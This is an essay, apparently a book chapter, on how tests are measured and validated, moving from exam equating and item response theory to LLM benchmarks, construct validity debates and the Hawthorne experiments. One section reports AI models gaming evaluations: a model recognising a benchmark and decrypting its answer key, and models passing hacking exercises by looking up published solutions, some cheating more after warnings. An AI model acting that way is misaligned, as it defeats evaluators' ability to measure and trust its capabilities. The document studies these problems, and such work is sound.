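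Suppose last year's pupils averaged 30 marks on the old paper and this year's average 27 on the new one, but both groups average 6 out of 10 on the same anchor questions. The groups seem equally able, so the examiner infers that the new paper is three marks harder and adds three marks to every score on it. Now suppose teachers have drilled this year's pupils on the anchor questions, raising their average on them to 7 although they know no more mathematics. The examiner will conclude that this year's pupils are abler and that the new paper is more than three marks harder, and will add more than three marks, so the leak of ten anchor questions inflates scores on all the other questions too.

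The questions that make scores comparable from year to year are also the ones most worth leaking. Texas released its questions after each exam but held back the unscored ones that linked one year's test to the next. That protected the link, but the new questions were so similar to the old ones in format and content that teachers could still prepare students for them. Ho and Polikoff describe a proposal by Koretz and Beguin to hide a small audit inside the test, with some questions on neglected parts of the subject and others that ask about familiar content in an unfamiliar way. A later trial found the idea promising but hard to fit into tests that were already short of space. Derek Neal proposed using two tests, a stable one with no stakes to track progress and an unpredictable one to judge schools. The second needs no questions linking it to other years because it only compares schools within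 the same year.

### Item response theory

Item response theory makes it possible to compare people who have answered different questions. Its two-parameter formula for the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is again ability, $b$ difficulty and $a$ sharpness, which examiners call discrimination. Once the examiner knows $a$ and $b$ for every question, the estimate of someone's ability is the value of $\theta$ that makes their actual answers most probable.

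Ana and Ben each get five of ten questions right. Every question has $a = 1$, but Ana's all have difficulty $-1$ and Ben's all have difficulty $+1$. When someone gets half of a set of equally hard questions right, their most probable ability is the one where $P = \tfrac{1}{2}$, so $\theta = b$. Ana's estimate is therefore $-1$ and Ben's is $+1$. On a question of difficulty 0, the formula gives Ana a 27% chance and Ben a 73% chance, although both scored 50%.

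It is tempting to conclude that hard questions are worth more marks, and Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, describes the theory in roughly this way. In the two-parameter model this isn't true of people who sat the same paper. Write $u_j = 1$ if the answer to question $j$ was correct and $0$ if it was wrong. The best estimate of $\theta$ solves

$$\sum_j a_j u_j = \sum_j a_j P_j(\theta).$$

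The answers enter only on the left, where they are weighted by discrimination. Difficulty does not appear there. Take four questions of difficulty 0, two with $a = 2$ and two with $a = 0.5$. Cara gets only the two sharp questions right, so the left side is 4 and the equation becomes

$$\frac{4}{1+e^{-2\theta}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta/2}} = 4,$$

which gives $\theta \approx 0.86$. Dan gets only the two blunt ones right, and his estimate is $-0.86$. They answered the same four questions and both scored 50%. Cara comes out ahead because success on a blunt question is weak evidence of ability.

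### Adaptive tests for language models

The theory can also be used to choose the next question. A question's information, meaning how much it narrows the estimate of ability, is $a^2P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the test-taker's chance of answering correctly and $a$ measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. Information is greatest when the chance is 50% and about five times smaller when it is 95%, so adaptive tests for people give harder questions to those who are doing well.

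Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this to AI in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*. They used the results of 102 language models to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of the questions in six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. Then they tested six other models, each saved at 61 to 94 points during training, using the method to choose each question based on the answers so far.

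The study measured validity by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same capability. With ten questions per benchmark, the adaptive method's average error in rank was 10.1, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing small question sets. There was almost no difference between the adaptive method and the strongest earlier method, which used 143 questions (8.6 and 8.7). The larger benefit was stability. A model's measured performance varies from one saved copy to the next, and the adaptive method reduced this variation to less than a third of its level under the strongest earlier method. On MMLU, the adaptive method was more valid and more stable than random selection, with a fiftieth of the questions. The questions with the lowest discrimination often had wrong answers in the key, so the method also avoids many of a benchmark's mistakes.

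All of this rests on assumptions that leaked questions violate. One is local independence, which means that among test-takers of equal ability, those who get one question right are no more likely to get another right. If an AI model's training data contained a batch of the questions, success on one suggests that it has seen the rest. Another assumption, a form of measurement invariance, is that each question has the same difficulty for every test-taker, but a leaked question is easier for models that have seen it than for those that haven't. Agreement between two benchmarks is only modest evidence of validity, because a developer may have prepared its model for both.

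The number of test-takers is another constraint. Examiners can calibrate a question on thousands of pupils, but Hofmann and colleagues had only 102 models. Federiakin notes that a developer who tracks a single model on a custom benchmark can't use the theory. The 102 models were also weaker than today's best systems, and if none of them could answer a question, their results are little help in judging how hard it is. Very long benchmarks make random error tiny, but even one with 16,000 questions can leave out a topic such as circles. Federiakin argues that no number of questions can be proved to cover something like "mathematical reasoning", which has endlessly many aspects.

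### Leaks and cheating in 2026

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 problems that test whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026) reports that the model got answers from material about the benchmark in 11 cases. Most were ordinary leaks, in which papers or blog posts had published the answers. In two runs the model inferred that it was probably taking a test, worked out which one, and decrypted the answer key. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, describes this as undermining the integrity of AI evaluation.

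When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, the model still got 8 right, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such cases for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got only 5 right on the rerun. So a model that used a leaked answer may or may not have needed it.

Cheating made a much bigger difference in an audit by the security company Dreadnode, described in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026). Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises from the Cybench benchmark and examined the full record of every attempt. The models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average, but only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. One earlier audit of the same benchmark found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts.

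Dreadnode's models could look up published solutions on the web, and the instructions in this part of the study did not forbid it, which probably explains some of the gap. When the instructions forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the share of attempts involving cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Kouremetis reports that four models cheated more after a warning, but each model had only 23 attempts per set of instructions, so chance may explain some of the increase. The 26.1% is also a cautious estimate of ability because it counts every cheated pass as a failure, and the BrowseComp reruns suggest that models could have solved some of those exercises honestly.

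The models differed widely. Kouremetis reports that one of the 22 did not cheat when nobody had forbidden it, while cheating inflated other models' pass rates up to fivefold. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. A ranking by raw scores on these exercises could therefore partly reflect how readily each model cheats.

### The exam room

Examiners keep the paper secret until the day of the exam and watch candidates while they write. AI testers can use the first safeguard to some extent. ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, has some public questions and a "semi-private" set used for scoring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier report that it had trained the model on only the public training questions. Anthropic had also used the public test questions. The published scores came from the semi-private set, which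 Anthropic had not trained on, so memorised answers can't explain them. Practice on similar puzzles might still explain them, just as practice on past papers might explain a pupil's exam marks.

However, benchmark questions are harder to keep secret than school exam questions. A commercial model usually runs on its developer's computers, so anyone who tests it has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to keep them. The developer could keep every question word for word, whereas a pupil leaves an exam remembering only a few.

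Supervising a model is in some ways easier than supervising a pupil, because a tester can record every search and command, while no invigilator can see everything a pupil looks at. The tester can also repeat the exam. Anthropic could rerun its 11 problems on a model with no memory of the earlier attempt, whereas a pupil who has seen the answer key may remember it. For the same reason, models have no retest effect in the human sense unless somebody trains them between sittings. Neither recording nor rerunning helps with answers that a model absorbed in training, because it still has them on every rerun. The supervision is also imperfect, since Anthropic's improved checks found cases in both models that its original checks had missed.

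For most tests, the tester can also disconnect the model from the internet. But BrowseComp measures web search, so the best a tester can do is block the pages that contain answers and keep looking for new ones. This is tedious, but everyone agrees on its purpose.

People agree less on what counts as cheating. A model that finds a published solution to a hacking exercise has done what a real attacker would do first, so someone worried about attacks on systems with well-known flaws may reasonably care about the 41.5% figure. Judging whether models can break into systems that nobody has written about requires the 26.1% figure or, better still, a set of new exercises. Dreadnode's instructions did not make clear which of these the benchmark was meant to measure until they ruled out searching.

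The audit test is the examiners' tool that AI evaluators would find hardest to copy. NAEP has avoided much of the pressure to coach partly because it gives no scores for individual schools, so teachers gain nothing by preparing pupils for it. Developers would likewise gain nothing by training for an AI benchmark that published no scores for individual models, but nobody could use it to choose between models.

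## What does an intelligence test measure? The dispute over construct validity

An audit test can expose inflated scores only if it measures the same thing as the test it audits. For school mathematics, anyone can check this by comparing the two syllabuses. Intelligence has no syllabus, and psychologists have no independent standard for checking an IQ test, whereas a thermometer can be checked in melting ice. Alfred Binet's scale, the ancestor of modern IQ tests, first won acceptance because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By the 1950s psychologists trusted the scale over the teachers, and they had to explain how a test could be more trustworthy than the standard that had justified it.

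### A network of predictions

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the best-known explanation. Cronbach and Meehl sat on an American Psychological Association committee that was deciding what publishers should investigate before releasing a test.

An employer can validate a block puzzle as a hiring test without any theory of what it measures, by computing the correlation between applicants' scores and the quality of their later work. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect linear relation in which both rise together.) An anxiety test can't be validated this way, because no single outcome defines anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety, or it might measure academic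 ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. In their example, scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense the students seem to their friends and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern fits anxiety much better than ambition.

Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to observable things. On their account, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs, and a test gains validity as more of the predictions about it come true.

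The best argument for intelligence tests draws on the history of measuring temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and the mercury column earned some trust because it roughly agreed with touch. It also gave different observers the same reading, and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same point on it. Eventually physicists had a theory that explained why mercury expands. By then, people trusted the thermometer over touch when the two disagreed. They similarly came to trust Binet's scale over teachers' judgments of pupils' intelligence, though without a theory as good as the physicists'.

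Cronbach and Meehl saw some of the weaknesses. If a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test or in the theory, and they accept that several ways of repairing the network may be "equally defensible" for a time. Validation also requires people to accept roughly the same network. Suppose one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean attacking people, and another includes hostility that a person keeps hidden. Evidence that a test picks up hidden hostility will convince the second psychologist that it measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. The psychologists disagree about the concept, and Cronbach and Meehl can only suggest that the one who rejects the test maker's theory validate the test again under their own.

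The method is also a lot of work. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers followed the recommendation to quantify validity with such networks, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Reading a table of correlations

Convergent evidence is a high correlation between tests of the same construct, and discriminant evidence is a lower correlation between tests of different constructs. The table below uses invented data for pupils who sat four papers.

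| | Maths, multiple choice | Maths, written | History, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Maths, written** | 0.60 | | |
| **History, multiple choice** | 0.44 | 0.20 | |
| **History, written** | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

The two maths papers correlate 0.60, which is convergent evidence. The written maths paper correlates only about 0.2 with either history paper, which is discriminant evidence. But the two multiple-choice papers correlate 0.44. If the other pairs of maths and history papers are a guide, knowledge of the two subjects accounts for only about 0.2 of this, and the rest probably comes from skill at multiple choice. A school that had set only the multiple-choice papers couldn't have separated the two. If every correlation in the table were 0.60, the papers might still measure something, but the school would have no evidence that mathematical ability was separate from being good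 at exams.

Correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a test reflects its construct, because the square of a correlation is the share of variation two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a creativity test that correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, at least 16% of what the test reliably measures is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, perhaps 36% or more is relevant. The relevant share then lies between 36% and 84%, a wide range for a test that a school might use to select pupils.

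### Whether the attribute has to exist

A measure can have the expected correlations without measuring the intended trait. Across a primary school, shoe size correlates with reading, vocabulary and arithmetic because older children have bigger feet, yet shoe size does not measure reading ability. Cronbach and Meehl could answer that a fuller network also covers children of the same age, among whom the correlation should vanish, but this only helps if somebody thinks to check.

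In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) think that the whole approach is misdirected. They call a test valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They therefore want researchers to study how the attribute produces the answers, instead of how it relates to other attributes. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh say more simply that a test is valid if it is true that its scores measure the attribute.

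Thermometers are also a good argument for this view. In the eighteenth century, many scientists thought that heat was a weightless fluid, so their network was wrong in an important place. Their thermometers still measured temperature well, because the mercury expanded as it got hotter.

The causal view also reveals failures that correlations might miss. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves. In that study, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, so skill at booking flights did not cause those passes. Presumably the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the bookings alone.

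An obvious objection is that nobody has shown that intelligence meets the first condition. If it doesn't exist as a single attribute, no test of it is valid, however useful the scores are. Borsboom and colleagues can accept this, because a definition of validity doesn't have to include a method for finding out which tests are valid. But a school still has to decide whether to use a test without knowing whether it is valid.

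Samuel Messick, whose 1989 chapter on validity strongly influenced the American professional standards, started from that decision. He and the standards treat validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself, and hold that it must be argued for with evidence. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists the kinds of evidence in this tradition: the content of the questions, the processes by which people answer them, the pattern among the answers, the relations of scores to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

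Messick's best argument is that a test's users need to know the consequences of using it. If a selection test keeps out pupils who would have coped well with the course, learning that it accurately measures vocabulary won't help its users. His opponents reply that including consequences in validity mixes a factual question with a moral one. They argue that a ruler is no less accurate when a fairground uses it to turn away short children unfairly.

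The two sides could agree on every fact about a test and still disagree about whether to call it valid. Their dispute is partly about the meaning of a word, but the meaning they choose affects what evidence test users need. On Messick's view, an employer who puts an old test to a new use has to find new evidence to support that use.

### Whether intelligence is a quantity

From 1990 onwards, the psychologist Joel Michell made a more basic objection, that psychologists assume mental attributes are quantities and have never shown it. Assigning numbers to something doesn't make it a quantity. The Mohs scale gives talc a hardness of 1 and diamond a 10, based on which mineral scratches which, but the step from 9 to 10 is far larger than the step from 8 to 9. If IQ is like this, a test can rank people, but "three points a decade" has no fixed meaning, because a point at one place on the scale may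 not equal a point at another.

Researchers can test this assumption, because if success depends only on ability minus difficulty, the harder of two questions must be harder for everybody. Item response theory allows exceptions. Take two questions of difficulty 0, one sharp ($a = 2$) and one blunt ($a = 0.5$). A weak test-taker, with ability −1, has a 12% chance on the sharp question and a 38% chance on the blunt one. A strong test-taker, with ability 1, has chances of 88% and 62%. The sharp question is therefore harder for the first person and easier for the second, so no single pair of difficulties can describe both. The problem disappears if every question is equally sharp, but real tests seldom fit that model exactly.

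Defenders of ordinary testing reply that the same thing can happen with height, which is a quantity. "Can you reach the top shelf?" separates tall people from short ones sharply, while "Do strangers ask if you play basketball?" does so less sharply. Short people may therefore be more likely to say yes to one question, and tall people to the other. Such a reversal shows that the questions don't follow a neat formula, but the attribute may still be a quantity. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to throw out every test with crossing questions, but it doesn't supply the evidence that Michell said was missing, that intelligence is a quantity. Researchers need that evidence to compare the size of gains at different IQ levels, though a school that only ranks pupils doesn't.

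### The general factor and its rivals

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed the general factor, $g$, to explain why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. At least two other explanations fit the same observation. Suppose three tests all correlate 0.5 with one another.

Spearman's explanation is a common cause. Each score is an equal mixture of $g$ and something peculiar to that test:

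$$x_i = \sqrt{0.5}\,g + \sqrt{0.5}\,s_i.$$

The tests share only $g$, so any two of them correlate $\sqrt{0.5} \times \sqrt{0.5} = 0.5$.

Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that tests correlate because they draw on some of the same mental processes. If each test draws on 100 small, independent processes of equal importance, and any two tests share 50 of them, their correlation is 50/100, again 0.5, even though none of the processes is general intelligence.

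The third explanation is a network. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that skills help one another to grow, as a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from word problems. Let each skill have its own independent source $e_i$ and gain a fifth of the level of the other two:

$$x_1 = e_1 + 0.2\,(x_2 + x_3),$$

and likewise for $x_2$ and $x_3$. Solving the three equations together makes $x_1$ proportional to $4e_1 + e_2 + e_3$ and $x_2$ proportional to $e_1 + 4e_2 + e_3$. If the sources vary equally, the correlation is

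$$\frac{4\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 1}{4^2+1^2+1^2} = \frac{9}{18} = 0.5.$$

Testing a million more people would only reproduce the same table more precisely, but an experiment might help us choose between the two explanations. In the network, training that strengthens the source of one skill also raises the other two skills, by a quarter as much. Under the common-cause explanation, training something specific to one test doesn't change scores on the other two. But if those scores did rise, a defender of $g$ could say that the training had improved $g$. The experiment would help only if both sides agreed beforehand on what sort of training could improve $g$.

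If the network explanation is right, $g$ summarizes how the skills vary together and does not correspond to anything that causes the scores. On Borsboom and colleagues' account, an IQ test would then not be a valid measure of $g$, even though every score and every prediction based on it would stay the same. But on Cronbach and Meehl's account, researchers could keep using the construct as long as its predictions held up.

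Even if $g$ is real, it might not be something inside each person. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that latent variable models make sense only if the latent variable is real, but that a cause of differences between people need not operate within any one of them. A pattern across people can differ from the pattern within each person. Fast typists, for example, tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any particular typist who speeds up makes more.

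### What benchmark makers claim

Makers of AI benchmarks have mostly not got as far as these arguments. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers from six leading conferences. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow 46,114 papers to 522, from which 29 experts chose the final 445 and recorded how each benchmark worked. Of these benchmarks, 78.2% had a definition of what they measured, but almost half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

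Of the papers in the review, 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with similar ones, a first step toward convergent evidence. The first figure counts every paper that argued for validity, however weak the argument. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without submitting them to a conference, so these percentages may not hold for some of the tests that developers cite most.

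Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be generally valid for grade-school maths, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for deciding which claims a score can support. An evaluator first decides whether the claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or about a construct. The evaluator then asks whether the claim goes beyond what the test measured, and whether it relies on a construct as an intermediate step. Claims further from the measurement need more evidence.

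In their example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They consider it reasonable to infer that the system can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, but a much bigger leap to infer that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. They seem right about the second inference, but the first is shakier than they suggest, because the Olympiad sticks to school-level topics, which don't include linear algebra. The inference therefore depends on the system having some general mathematical ability, or on a guess about what its training covered. Still, anyone following their procedure would ask the question that exposes this weakness, and wouldn't discard a score just because somebody had overinterpreted it.

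### General ability in language models

Language models' test scores also yield a general factor like $g$, and its meaning is also disputed. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 groups of multiple-choice tasks, such as following a series of swaps or detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between groups was 0.64. Ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Earlier researchers had found a similar factor and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns considers the factor a stand-in for a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, or adjustable values.

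To separate the two, Kearns combined a rule from computer science, that capabilities grow with the logarithm of size, with one from psychology, that scores reflect capabilities plus error:

$$f = w\log n + u, \qquad x = Lf + e.$$

Here $n$ is the number of parameters, $f$ is a model's list of capabilities, $w$ is how strongly each capability depends on size, and $u$ is the part that size doesn't explain. The scores $x$ are on a scale that corrects for guessing and for levelling off near 100%. $L$ contains the loadings, and $e$ is the error specific to each group of tasks.

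In this analysis the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The change of scale, more than the allowance for size, seems to have removed the general factor, because the split was nearly the same (41%, 37% and 14%) when Kearns left out the size term and kept the corrected scale. Size also explained only 47% of the variation in the original factor. That is a lot for one design choice, but it leaves room for something else that the tasks have in common. Kearns has shown that a general factor in benchmark scores can disappear under a different analysis, but not that the original factor was simply model size.

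Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, looked for separate abilities within MMLU using the answers of 1,000 openly available models to its 14,042 questions. They concluded that the total score mainly reflects recall of facts rather than reasoning. When they estimated one ability for science and mathematics and another for all other subjects, the two correlated at 0.965.

Their statistics rule out a perfect correlation, so the two abilities are distinct. But the correlation is 0.965, which means each ability accounts for about 93% of the variation in the other. The wide range of model sizes, from 3.2 million parameters to over 180 billion, probably raises the correlation, because the smallest models would have been bad at everything. Among models of similar strength, the two abilities might be less correlated.

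The practical effect is also uncertain. Of the 50 models with the best total scores, 11 were not among the best 50 at science and mathematics. But those subjects make up less than a quarter of the test, and rankings based on fewer questions are noisier. Paquin and Jain found that random sets of questions of the same size would displace about 7 of the 50, and that the difference between 11 and 7 could be due to chance. Science is also not the same as reasoning. College biology takes a lot of memorising, and MMLU classifies formal logic outside the sciences. The audit makes a decent case for publishing separate scores, but checking its claim about recall and reasoning would require a test that separates the two.

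### Whether to use human tests on AI at all

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) argues that a language model's IQ or personality score need not mean what a person's would. It compares such a score to a reading of 0 from a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm, which doesn't mean that the robot is dead. Psychologists choose and calibrate test questions on a particular group, such as English-speaking adults. Answers from outside that group still produce a score, but nobody has established what it measures.

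Their example from personality testing is persuasive. Some researchers report that models have human-like average scores. But human averages lie near the middle of a five-point scale (2.89 to 3.66 in one sample), and because many of the statements are reverse-scored, a model that gives the same answer to everything also lands near the middle. Human-like averages are therefore poor evidence of personality. Lin reports that some models agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts.

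Sühr and colleagues also argue that we can't assume measurement invariance, the condition that equal ability gives equal expected scores, *between* models. MMLU has 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions, so extra training in law will raise a model's total considerably. But it would be absurd to say the training had raised the model's general intelligence. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, newer models owed their lead on MMLU to practice with the format, which suggests that the problem is real.

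There are still good arguments for giving AI models human tests. These tests come with human scores to compare against, which new tests designed for AI would lack. A company can find out whether a model can answer bar-exam questions without a theory of legal intelligence. Researchers can also check invariance between people and models, but only by giving both the same test. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are good for comparing models. They cite research in which image-recognition models kept their ranking on new versions of the tests, even though their scores changed, but add that this stability depends on the models having had the same training data.

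As they acknowledge, a test designed for AI would also need a population to calibrate it on, and it isn't clear what that would be. One leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them variants of a few originals, and new ones keep arriving. Psychologists also had to deal with a changing population because of the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores between generations, but human generations are about 20 years apart.

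Lin suggests a compromise, "computational analogs" of human constructs, which keep a construct's role in a theory but not the human mechanisms behind it. A researcher might study whether threatening prompts make a model more cautious across many tasks without claiming that it feels anxious. Lin would also require more evidence for stronger claims. Someone who uses a model to sort text needs to show that it is accurate and consistent, while someone who says that it simulates anxiety has to show much more. This approach seems better than a ban, because the problem with giving a chatbot an IQ score is what people conclude from it.

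### Prediction without a settled construct

Perhaps none of this matters if the scores predict what people care about. Cronbach and Meehl agreed that the employer with the block puzzle doesn't need a construct. A company choosing a model to answer customers' emails is in the same position, because it can try each candidate on last month's emails and count the good replies.

Kearns's results give this view some support. A rival method reduces benchmark scores to a few components that, according to Kearns, have no clear meaning as capabilities. The structured model predicted performance on tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference could easily have arisen by chance ($p = 0.64$). Interpretable capabilities therefore had no proven advantage in prediction. However, the omitted tasks came from the same collection as the rest and had the same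 multiple-choice format.

Prediction gets harder in unfamiliar situations. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a counsellor often has to forecast how someone will behave in a situation for which nobody has data. The counsellor must then reason from what psychologists know about anxious people in general, which requires a construct such as anxiety. Correlations can also break down once people try to improve the score itself, as teachers did in Kentucky and as doctors risk doing with surrogate endpoints, the easily measured outcomes that stand in for the ones that matter.

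Safety evaluators are often in the counsellor's position. They may want to know whether a model would deceive its operators in circumstances that have never occurred, so they have no outcomes to correlate with the test results. They have to argue that honesty in the test and honesty in those circumstances are the same attribute. If one evaluator counts only false statements as dishonest and another also counts misleading silence, the first may then pass a model that the second would fail on the same transcripts.

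## The Hawthorne factory experiments and the effect of being observed

Evaluators who agree on what honesty is can still get a misleading result if the subject behaves better during the test than outside it. Researchers who study people call this the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being studied. It is named after a factory near Chicago, but the story in many textbooks that workers there produced more whatever the experimenters did is mostly wrong. Later studies provide better evidence for the effect, though its size varies enormously between them.

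### The lighting tests

In the 1920s the Hawthorne Works of the Western Electric Company employed about 35,000 people making telephone equipment. A committee of the National Research Council wanted to know whether better lighting would make workers more productive. Levitt and List (2009) describe the committee's tests in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*. The tests ran from November 1924 to April 1927 in three departments, where the women studied mostly wound coils of wire or assembled relays, the switches in a telephone exchange. The experimenters varied the artificial light and recorded how fast the women worked.

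The old lamps gave 4 foot-candles of light. In the first winter all three departments took part, and the light went as high as 36. From February 1926 the experimenters changed the lighting for only one department, though they kept recording output in the other two until the end of the summer. Finally they moved that department to a room with blacked-out windows and lowered the light in steps from 11.5 foot-candles to 1.4. They made every change on a Monday and told the women about each one.

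Nobody analysed the results properly at the time, but two anecdotes from a 1939 book about the experiments became well known. *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?* (Jones, 1992) retells both. In one, two women kept up their pace in light about as bright as moonlight. In the other, workers said whether they preferred the old or the new lighting, although an electrician had only replaced the bulbs with identical ones.

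### The relay assembly room

The best-known experiment began in April 1927 with five women who assembled relays. According to *The Hawthorne defect* (1982), the researchers secretly recorded the women's output for two weeks and then moved them to a separate test room. Over the next five years they changed the length and number of rest breaks, the working day and the working week. Jones counts 24 periods with different conditions over 270 weeks. In the test room, the women also had fans, fewer types of relay to assemble, and an observer who took over some of the supervisor's work. Their pay also changed early on, to depend on the output of the five women instead of a much larger group.

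Franke and Kaul (1978), in *The Hawthorne Experiments*, reported that average output rose from 49.7 relays an hour in the first period to 71.5 in the 23rd, an increase of 44%.

Jones quotes a 1982 textbook that claims output rose with every change, and kept rising even when the experimenters restored the poor lighting and took away the breaks and incentive pay. The textbook conflates two experiments, and Franke and Kaul's data show that the women in the relay room kept their incentive pay.

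The women lost their breaks for twelve weeks in the autumn of 1928, when the researchers also restored the original 48-hour week. Hourly output per worker fell from 62.8 relays to 60.7, but the women were now working 48 hours a week instead of about 42, so weekly output rose from 2,617 relays to 2,914. That weekly rise looks like the paradox in the textbooks. The hourly rate was still well above the 51.0 relays recorded in the summer of 1927, with the same hours, no scheduled breaks and the same kind of pay. The group had become faster, but managers had replaced two of the five women in January 1928.

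### What the reanalyses found

Franke and Kaul thought that the replacement was the main cause of the rise. They fitted this equation to the 23 periods:

$$\text{relays per hour} = 50.5 + 8.64D + 6.18E + 0.18R.$$

$D$ is 0 before the replacement and 1 afterwards, $E$ changes from 0 to 1 when the Great Depression starts, and $R$ is the scheduled rest time in minutes per day. For the 23rd period, with 25 minutes of rest, the equation gives 69.8 relays, close to the actual 71.5. It accounts for 97% of the variation between periods. Franke and Kaul concluded that discipline, rest and fear of losing one's job explained the gains, and that kinder supervision could explain little of them.

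The close fit is less impressive than it looks because $D$ and $E$ each switch on once and stay on, so they also pick up the effect of anything that improved gradually over the five years, such as practice. $D$ also combines two effects that Franke and Kaul acknowledge, the arrival of faster workers and the warning to those who stayed. Still, they showed that the data have explanations other than the workers' pleasure at being singled out.

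Jones tested the textbook claim. If the women were responding to the fact of a change, whatever it was, their output should have jumped whenever something changed. But for all five regular workers, average output was slightly lower in the week of a major change than in the week before. Jones then allowed for illness, heat waves, faulty materials and the direct effects of the changes themselves, and tried a broader definition of change that counted 88 weeks instead of 24. Jones found "slender or no evidence" of a Hawthorne effect.

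The one version of the claim still possible is that the special treatment raised output from the first day in the test room and continued to do so for five years. Jones accepts that the data can't test this. There was no control group, so under this version the whole experiment is a single data point.

The lighting data were missing until Levitt and List found them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Output rose sharply on the Mondays when the light changed, but it rose just as sharply on other Mondays, because the women produced very little on Saturdays. An experimenter who compared the last day under the old lamps with the first day under the new ones would have seen an improvement nearly every time. The drop in output when the experiments paused for the summer of 1926 is also weak evidence for the legend, because it occurred in the two departments where the experiments had ended a year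 earlier. In the journal version of their paper, Levitt and List (2011) call the patterns in existing descriptions "entirely fictional".

Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. Output was 3 to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, even after allowing for the light level and long-run trends. But this difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month, so it may reflect some other improvement in the one department where the tests continued. The women also responded slightly more to artificial light, which they knew the experimenters controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in the lamps altered output by less than 1%.

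Better statistics were enough to disprove the claim that every change raised output. But no reanalysis can establish whether five years of attention made the relay workers faster, because nobody kept records on a comparable group that got no attention.

### Randomising attention

McCarney, Warner and colleagues (2007), in *The Hawthorne Effect*, randomly varied how much attention participants received, which the Hawthorne researchers had not done. They were running a trial of ginkgo, a herbal extract, in 176 people with mild to moderate dementia. They randomly assigned each participant to ginkgo or a placebo, and separately to intensive or minimal follow-up. The intensive group had full assessments at the start and after two, four and six months. The minimal group had a shorter assessment at the start and a full one at six months, and got their pills by post in between.

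Ginkgo made no difference, but the group with intensive follow-up did 2.0 points better than the minimal group on a 70-point test of memory and thinking (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 3.9). Trials of the standard dementia drugs have reported benefits of about this size. Yet the intensive group rated their quality of life 1.4 points lower than the minimal group did, on a scale from 13 to 52. McCarney and colleagues suggest that frequent visits may have made them more aware of their illness, or more honest about it.

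The researchers doubted that taking part in a study had improved anyone's cognition. By the end, the intensive group had taken the test two more times than the other group, and some of its advantage may come from the retest effect that psychologists find in job applicants. The researchers used fresh word lists at each visit to reduce this effect. But they could not blind the follow-up, and those who scored the test could have known which group a participant was in. Only 140 of the 176 participants provided data for this result. The trial is decent evidence that closer follow-up changes test scores, but it doesn't show why.

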